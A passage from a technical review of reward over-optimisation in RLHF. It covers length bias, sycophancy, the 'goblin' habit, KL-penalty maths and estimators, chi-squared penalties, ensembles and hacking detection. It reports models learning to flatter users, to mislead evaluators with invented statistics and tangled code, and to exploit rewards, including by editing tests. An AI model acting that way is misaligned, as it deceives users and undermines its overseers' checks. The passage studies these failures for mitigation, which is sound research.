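The preference for length was much weaker in the labels than in the reward models. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that their predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most pairs. Confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favour the longer answer. A small set of easy, length-biased examples may therefore have shaped the scores for the other examples.

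Balancing the training pairs by length had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This suggests that a reward model can learn not to rely on length if the data contain other features it can learn. None of the remedies that Singhal and colleagues tried worked on all three datasets.

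### Agreement with the user

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies reporting that human evaluators often approve flawed answers that are assertive, verbose or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear).

Optimisation can turn people's mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the policy. Suppose people choose the answer that agrees with them 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. A Bradley–Terry model that fits those choices perfectly gives the agreeing answer a reward lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), which raises the odds of agreement by a factor of about 58. A policy that started at even odds would then agree 98% of the time, even though the reward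 model predicted people's choices correctly.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

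Before the release, offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because flattery can make users like it more. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

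### A verbal habit that OpenAI traced to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a more trivial habit with a clearer link to a reward. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

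The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which could explain some of this. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. Because the comparison was within the same tasks, it is less likely that the words just appeared more often in tasks that earned higher rewards anyway.

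The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions without those instructions grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it also had the habit.

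OpenAI does not specify whether the reward came from a model trained on preferences or from a language model following a written rubric. Either way, the reward was higher for outputs with a feature its designers had not intended to encourage. The investigation began with complaints about odd, overfamiliar language, because no training metric had shown the problem.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

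A developer can spot padding or goblins by reading a few answers. Wen and colleagues studied a problem that is harder to spot, in which training makes wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them.

Their first task used questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team optimised it with PPO against either a general reward model, trained on users' preferences between chatbots, or a task-specific one, trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages. For the second task, programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

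Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues compared the verdicts on answers with answer keys written without time limits, and the verdicts on programs with the results of the full set of tests.

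| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model, questions | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model, questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two simple tests, programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't account for the increase. The evaluators didn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. Most evaluators, including 90% of the programmers, made more mistakes when judging the trained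 model's output.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. Its faulty programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote before training had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and was much easier to recognise as wrong.

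Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the deception, since reinforcement learning alone did not produce it to the same degree. Such deception does not require intent. If convincing arguments earn more reward, training will make them more common whether or not they are true.

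The evaluators worked under tight time limits, and the models were small even for 2024. People with more time or better tools might catch more of the errors, but the errors might be harder to find in a more capable model's output.

### Errors that come from the labels

For any answer, let q be its true quality, h the quality that labellers see in it, and r the reward model's score, all on the same scale. The error in the score is then

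r − q = (r − h) + (h − q).

The first bracket is the reward model's error in imitating the labellers, which more data, a larger network or a better design can reduce. The second bracket is the labellers' own error. Random slips largely average out over many comparisons, but errors that most labellers share do not. A reward model that imitated these labellers perfectly would reproduce their shared errors.

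Both errors may be present in the length results. Labellers' slight preference for longer answers might reflect useful detail or a shared bias, and the labels alone don't show which. The increase from that slight preference to a correlation of 0.72 probably came largely from the reward model. In the 60% example of sycophancy, by contrast, the first bracket is zero, yet the policy still agrees almost every time.

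Matching human judgement more closely might do little to improve a reward, as the programming reward in Wen and colleagues' study shows. That reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts, so making the reward imitate people still better would have done little to make the programs correct.

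Scoring smaller parts of an answer doesn't remove this limit. If readers believe an invented statistic, a reward model that learns from their judgements can give that sentence a high score. Reducing shared errors requires better judgements, from labellers with more time, relevant expertise or tools for checking claims. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether people who give more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead. Such feedback could help if checking sentence by sentence led labellers to notice the invented statistic, because the reward model would then learn from different labels.

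## What does the KL penalty do, and when does it fail?

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves to exploit a reward model's errors, but it does not correct them. It subtracts more from an answer's reward the further the answer's probability rises above its probability under the reference policy. The penalty grows slowly, so if the reward model scores an answer highly enough, the policy can still learn to produce that answer most of the time.

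### The policy that the penalty aims for

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is the average of r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over the policy's own answers. The policy that maximises it, which is also the starting point for DPO, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, rearrange this as r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

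β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the KL term depends on the policy. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose one answer exploits the reward model. The reference policy writes it once in 1,000 times and it scores 5, while every other answer scores 0. The formula gives:

| β | Final probability of the exploit | Average proxy reward | KL from the reference policy |
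|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.06 | 0.02 nats |
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.65 | 0.51 nats |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 4.78 | 6.4 nats |

Halving β from 2 to 1 still leaves the exploit fairly rare, but halving it again, to 0.5, makes the policy write it almost every time. The policy writes the exploit half the time at β = 5 / log 999, or about 0.72. In general, an exploit takes over once β falls below roughly its score advantage divided by log(1/p), where p is its starting probability. A low starting probability offers little protection, because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of p. If the reference policy wrote the exploit once in a million times, the threshold would still be 0.36.

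The formula uses only an answer's score and its starting probability, so the penalty has the same effect on a rare, excellent answer as on the exploit. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score is equivalent to halving β, so a value that was safe with one reward model may be unsafe with another.

### From the formula to the training code

Computing the KL divergence exactly is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Training code instead estimates it from answers the policy generates, and in 2025 researchers showed that several popular estimation methods give the wrong gradient.

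*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares the two most common estimators, K1 and K3, which both work token by token. Let u be the probability of a token under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. K1 is −log u, the log-ratio in the objective above, and K3 is u − 1 − log u. Suppose the current policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the reference policy gives them 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14, the true KL, but K3 varies much less and is never negative, so many developers prefer it.

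Implementations differ in where they apply the KL estimate. InstructGPT subtracts it from the reward, so the penalty acts on every token even though the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no value model, instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it.

Subtracting the KL estimate from the reward and differentiating it inside the loss give different gradients. A change to the policy alters the average KL by changing both the estimate for each answer and how often the policy writes that answer. A correct gradient includes both effects, but the loss placement captures only the first and the reward placement only the second. For K1, the first effect averages zero because probabilities must add up to 1. K1 is therefore correct in the reward, but in the loss it applies no penalty on average.

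Shah and colleagues confirmed the errors on a toy model small enough for an exact calculation. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
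| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Wrong | Stable |

Training with K1 in the loss became unstable at two of the four values of β for Qwen and three of the four for Llama. Correct gradients also improved results on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions not used in training.

Using K3 in the loss is common and trains stably, but its average gradient at each token is that of the KL divergence from the reference policy to the current one, the reverse of the intended direction. This reversed divergence mainly penalises the policy for making the reference policy's likely outputs less probable, and it penalises new behaviour less. If the exploit in the example above were a single token, this penalty would let its probability reach about 60% at β = 2, whereas the intended penalty would hold it to 1.2%.

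Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had already found such mistakes in several open-source projects and papers. Some code also left out the effect of early tokens on later ones, so it computed only part of the gradient. A third estimator, K2, is half the squared log-ratio, and differentiating it does give the right gradient on average. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports smooth training with K2 and instability with K3 in diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. K3 contains an exponential of the log-ratio, which magnifies any error in a model's estimated likelihoods.

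Shah and colleagues used verifiable rewards, so their experiments do not show how much these errors worsen over-optimisation of a learned reward model. They do show that the KL weight β alone doesn't specify the penalty. Two studies reporting β = 0.1 may have trained towards different objectives, which matters for any comparison between whole-answer and segment-level rewards.

The weight β can also change during training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that developers often adjust β to hold the KL near a target, raising it when the KL is too high and lowering it when the KL is too low. The scale of the scores then matters less. If the exploit scored 50 instead of 5, a policy trained with a fixed β of 1 would produce it almost every time, but a KL target of 0.51 nats would still hold its probability to 13%.

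### Does the penalty do more than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO runs where the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty changed how far the policy ended up from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, but not the gold reward it earned at a given distance. A penalised policy did no better than an unpenalised one that had reached the same KL partway through training.

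At any given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. The optimal-policy formula suggests a reason. No policy at the same KL can have a higher proxy reward than π*, because it would then also score higher than π* on the penalised objective. The penalty therefore helps the policy earn more proxy reward at a given KL, including reward that comes from the reward model's errors.

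Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. They also point out that even without a KL penalty, PPO limits each update, which slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why. Singhal and colleagues' length-only policies did better with the penalty than without it. This suggests that the penalty can do more than stop training early, although the comparison did not hold the KL fixed.

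If the penalty works like early stopping, choosing β is as hard as choosing when to stop. Either choice requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is what the reward model was supposed to provide. As a rough theoretical guide, Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt. With 100,000 comparisons, the budget is 11.5 nats if all of them are relevant and 6.9 nats if only one in 100 is. In practice, p is hard to measure, and their model treats rewards as independent random draws, which is a large simplification.

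### When a tiny KL buys unlimited reward

Kwa and colleagues prove that for some reward errors, no setting of the KL penalty is safe. These errors must be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. For example, a distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, but a normal distribution is not.

Their proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the reference policy. For a high score t, the new policy raises the chance of scoring above t to c/t, and keeps the relative probabilities of answers on each side of t unchanged. The answers above t raise the average proxy reward by about c or more. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the reference policy's chance of scoring above t. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows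 more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

The table shows the cost of raising the average proxy reward by at least 10 in this way:

| Score threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL cost, tail of 1/t³ | KL cost, tail of e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

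When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, rarer and more extreme exploits need less KL to produce the same gain in average reward. The average proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the KL approaches zero. If true quality has a light tail, a KL near zero allows almost no change in its average, so answers stay about as good as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although in their theorem quality merely fails to improve. The optimal-policy formula also fails because Z is infinite at every β, so there is no best policy for training to approach.

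If quality and error instead both have light tails and are independent, Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, and rises without limit if quality has no upper bound. This happens because e^(r/β) splits into one factor for quality and another for error, so the policy shifts towards better answers whatever the errors are. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a β of 0.5 raises its average by 2 points.

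### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked roughly like a bell curve. The shape of Starling's score distribution on random tokens was ambiguous.

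Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to attack language models. The best sequence they found scored only 2.6 points above the average for ordinary text, and the Llama model would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence to gain 0.026 points of reward. Picking higher-scoring ordinary answers would gain far more reward per nat.

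This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, too many for a search to cover. The tests also measured the tail of the score, which only suggests what the tail of the error looks like. Even if the error has a heavy tail, ordinary training may never find the policies described in the proof.

If reward models have light tails, and light-tailed independent errors do no lasting harm, the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. Their example is a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, the very highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive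 errors, so heavy optimisation brings quality back to average. If errors tend to raise the scores of poor answers, quality can fall below where it started. Kwa and colleagues also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

A fixed KL budget may be more vulnerable than a fixed β. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks and how extreme each hack is. Once it has used its whole budget, it can still raise its proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme, if it saves KL by lowering quality or hacking less often. They argue that lowering quality would usually lose it less reward. This is an informal argument, not a theorem, but it is a reason not to treat KL alone as a safety check. Judged by KL, the policies with thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 in the table above would both look almost unchanged by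 training.

### A penalty that rises faster

The KL penalty is weak against exploits because it charges for the logarithm of the increase in an answer's probability. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely costs only 6.9 per use, before multiplying by β. The chi-squared divergence charges for the increase itself:

χ² = average over the policy's answers of [ π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1 ].

The same answer now costs 999.

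*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL penalty lets an answer's probability under the optimal policy grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β). Adding the chi-squared divergence to the penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. In the example with the exploit that scores 5, this mixed penalty would hold the exploit's probability to 0.3% at β = 2, 0.4% at β = 1 and 0.9% at β = 0.5. The KL penalty alone allows 95.7% at β = 0.5.

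Chi-squared is also more closely related to the reward model's errors. Developers can measure those errors on the reference policy's answers, but they need to know how large the errors will be on the trained policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the trained policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. Suppose the exploit's true reward is 0. Because the reference policy rarely produces the exploit, the root-mean-square error on its answers is only 0.16, and the reward model would look excellent in a test on those answers. At β = 0.5 with the ordinary KL penalty, √(1 + χ²) is about 30, so the upper bound on the average error is 4.8, and the trained policy's proxy reward is in fact too high by that amount.

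Heavy tails are also less dangerous under this penalty. For the 1/t³ tail, the three policies in the earlier table have chi-squared divergences of about 10,000, 100,000 and 10 million, so more extreme exploits are penalised more heavily instead of less. The protection fails only if the tail is so heavy that the reward has infinite variance.

#### What the theory guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a property that a useful proxy should have: on answers from the reference policy, its scores correlate with true reward. Write that correlation as ρ, and measure each kind of reward in standard deviations under the reference policy. They prove that

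true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ].

With ρ = 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 must have truly improved by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy gain is 1.1 and χ² is 4, the lower bound is negative, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from.

The bound gives a training objective that subtracts σ√(1 − ρ²)·√χ² from the proxy reward, where σ is the proxy reward's standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, concludes that a weakly correlated proxy needs a stronger pull towards the reference policy. A developer could estimate ρ before training by having people carefully judge a sample of the reference policy's answers, but this would miss any error those people share. Any policy for which the right-hand side of the bound is positive is a real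 improvement, but training may not find one.

Huang and colleagues prove a different guarantee for training on a fixed set of comparisons. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. With enough comparisons, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference policy already writes reasonably often. DPO has no such guarantee, and Huang and colleagues construct a case in which it either over-optimises or learns too little for every choice of β.

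The guarantee holds only if human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve it for more general preferences. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to 5, so it is of little use for estimating how many comparisons a real project needs. The best β depends on quantities that the developer does not know.

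#### What it costs

A penalty that limits every rare answer also limits the rare answers that are truly better. If the answer that scores 5 in the example deserves its score, a policy with the mixed penalty at β = 0.5 still writes it less than 1% of the time. Raising that to 96% would require lowering β to about 0.005, which would remove the protection against exploits of the same size. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the loss from limiting good answers grows in proportion to β, while the loss from over-optimisation grows in proportion to 1/β. The chi-squared penalty improves this trade-off, but the developer still has to choose β.

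Experiments support the claim that chi-squared tolerates a badly chosen β. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the win rates against a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

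With the usual DPO settings (top row), the difference between the win rates of χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO is far better when training runs too long or β is too small, though its win rate also falls with four passes at the larger β. χPO also stays closer to the reference policy at the same β, so equal values of β do not constrain the two methods equally. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, but its best win rate is not clearly higher than DPO's.

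Laidlaw and colleagues' results for RLHF look similar. They used a larger reward model as the gold reward and tuned each penalty separately. The starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. That difference of 0.13 is weak evidence that chi-squared reaches a higher peak, because it is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.27, and the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of weights. Both penalties prevented a large fall in gold reward. Stopping an unpenalised run early might have prevented it too, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding.

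### When to keep the penalty

PPO and GRPO dominate current training, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The standard versions of both include a KL penalty, but a developer can switch it off by setting β to zero, and Shah and colleagues describe the design choices in open-source training code as inconsistent.

The KL penalty is most worth keeping when the reward comes from a learned model, because it keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score. It also helps prevent the policy from drifting into strange language or forgetting skills that the reward doesn't measure.

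The penalty is less useful with a verifiable reward, because a program that compares final answers stays accurate on unfamiliar text. It can also do more harm, because the threshold that holds back exploits also holds back correct solutions to hard problems. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The optimal policy then solves it only 2.7% of the time at β = 0.3, but 95.7% of the time at β = 0.1. A developer who wants the policy to learn solutions it almost never produced before therefore has good reason to make the penalty very small or remove it. However, this also leaves the policy freer to exploit gaps in the checking program, for example by editing the tests if it has access to them.

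Some KL penalty may still be worth keeping for stability. To save time, many systems update the policy on answers written by a slightly older version of it. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilise this kind of training, even though none of the estimators they studied gives an exactly correct gradient here.

A KL penalty can also fail when an agent acts over many steps, because small changes at each step can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less at each step. Its individual choices stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising the KL between individual choices gave a true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the starting policy's −72.6. The true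 reward rose to −47.6 when the penalty was instead on the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, but they did not test any such models.

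## What else reduces over-optimisation?

Developers can also reduce over-optimisation by making the reward model harder to exploit, or by lowering the policy's reward when the score is uncertain. Combining several reward models helps if they make different mistakes, and retraining on fresh labels helps if people can recognise the mistakes. Neither method corrects errors that all the labellers share. A fair test of segment-level rewards would compare them with these methods as well as with a whole-answer reward that has no such safeguards.

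### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. It leaves each model as it is and changes how training uses the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining them: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement. With invented scores and λ = 0.5, the three rules work like this:

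| Answer | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fools one model | 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Averaging ranks the answer that one reward model overrates above the sound answer, but the other two rules do not. None of the three rules detects the answer that all five models overrate.

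The 2023 experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design with small open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging led to it when the labels were noisy. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the final gold reward was about 30% higher for ensembles than for single models on clean labels, and about 75% higher on noisy ones.

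PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. With PPO, an ensemble helped mainly by allowing a much weaker KL penalty.

The three rules differ in how pessimistic they are about uncertain scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula:

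effective reward = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) ).

The average is over the scores that the answer might deserve, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. The first two terms of the formula's expansion give the average minus variance/(2β), which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). This approximation is exact only if the scores are normally distributed. At β = 1, the answer that fools one model gets 0.7 from the full formula but −0.8 from the approximation, because a single very high score greatly increases the variance, which the approximation subtracts.

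### Errors that every member shares

Reward models built from the same pretrained network may have the same weaknesses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and factually consistent news summaries.

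On ordinary test data, the 25 models for each size and task were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation selects. On Reddit summaries and dialogue, two models with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining as the one that chose the winner rated that winner more highly than other models did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors.

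Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models. The earlier experiments used ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning. Pretraining several networks is expensive, and it did not prevent all reward hacking. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models had similar biases, so their scores did not reveal these problems.

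Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for the Reddit and dialogue tasks, which may partly explain why their conclusions are less favourable to ensembles. When a synthetic gold reward provides the training labels, evaluating against it can't reveal biases that the proxies learned from those labels.

There is a simple limit to what averaging can do. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average over m members has variance

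σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ).

If the errors of the reward models in an ensemble have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. More recent work has not removed this limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors under optimisation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward when human annotators disagree, as well as when the models do, but a response that all the models and annotators overrate in the same way would still receive its full reward.

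Ensembles also need more computation, because every member must score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared network or averaging the parameters of several models into one. Sharing more of the network saves computation but probably makes the members' errors more alike.

### Bounding the score

A developer can also cap the reward for any answer, for example by passing the reward model's score through the logistic function σ from the Bradley–Terry model, which maps every score to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a routine answer scores 0, a good one 1 and an exploit 5. The gap between the exploit and the good answer is four times the gap between the good and routine answers. After the transformation, the scores are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99, so the two gaps are almost equal.

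A developer can use as the reward the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer to the same prompt. To calculate it, the developer subtracts the reference answer's score from the new answer's score and applies a sigmoid function to the difference. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the reward, so training does little to push the policy towards extreme scores.

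Bounding the reward also rules out the catastrophic case that Kwa and colleagues describe, in which a policy gains unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can raise its average reward by at most √(K/2), or about 0.035 when K is 0.0024.

Like an ensemble, bounding the reward changes how training uses the score but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. The exploit still ranks first, so best-of-n still selects it. Reinforcement learning will also push the policy towards it if the KL penalty is weak enough. Bounding also reduces the reward for turning a very good answer into an excellent one.

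### Filtering what the reward model can use

An information bottleneck tries to improve the reward model itself. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend their earlier design, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a list of noisy numbers before scoring it. For each number, the network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the score depends on a random draw from that curve. The loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r is

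−log σ( score of c − score of r ) + β · ( KL_c + KL_r ).

Each KL term measures how far an answer's bell curves are from standard ones with mean 0 and spread 1. A number that keeps its standard curve adds no penalty and carries no information about the answer. Recording a feature of the answer adds to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if the feature helps predict which answer people chose. The β that weights these terms is separate from the weight of the KL penalty on the policy.

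The bottleneck should make the reward model less likely to learn chance patterns in its training data, but it can't reliably remove biases in the labels. If people choose longer answers slightly more often, length helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck may keep information about length.

#### Using the bottleneck to detect hacking

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify hacked answers by looking for excessive caution, off-target replies, and verbose or repetitive text. In the bottleneck's numbers, these answers lay far from those that the model had written before reinforcement learning. The distance they use is

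D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

where s is the new answer's list of numbers, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the lists for the earlier answers. This measures each shift relative to the usual variation. A shift of 0.5 counts as half a unit for a feature with a spread of 1, but as five units for a feature with a spread of 0.1.

The team uses D in two ways. First, they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Like a KL penalty, this limits how far the policy moves, but it counts movement only in features that the reward model uses. Switching from American to British spelling would raise the KL, but should add little to D if spelling doesn't affect people's preferences.

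The second use is to detect hacking during training. If the earlier answers roughly follow a bell curve, a developer can calculate the distance that only 1% of them should exceed. The detector flags any new answer beyond that distance, and a growing share of flagged answers suggests hacking. With less robust reward models, the share was low early in training and then rose sharply. A developer could stop training at that point without collecting new human labels.

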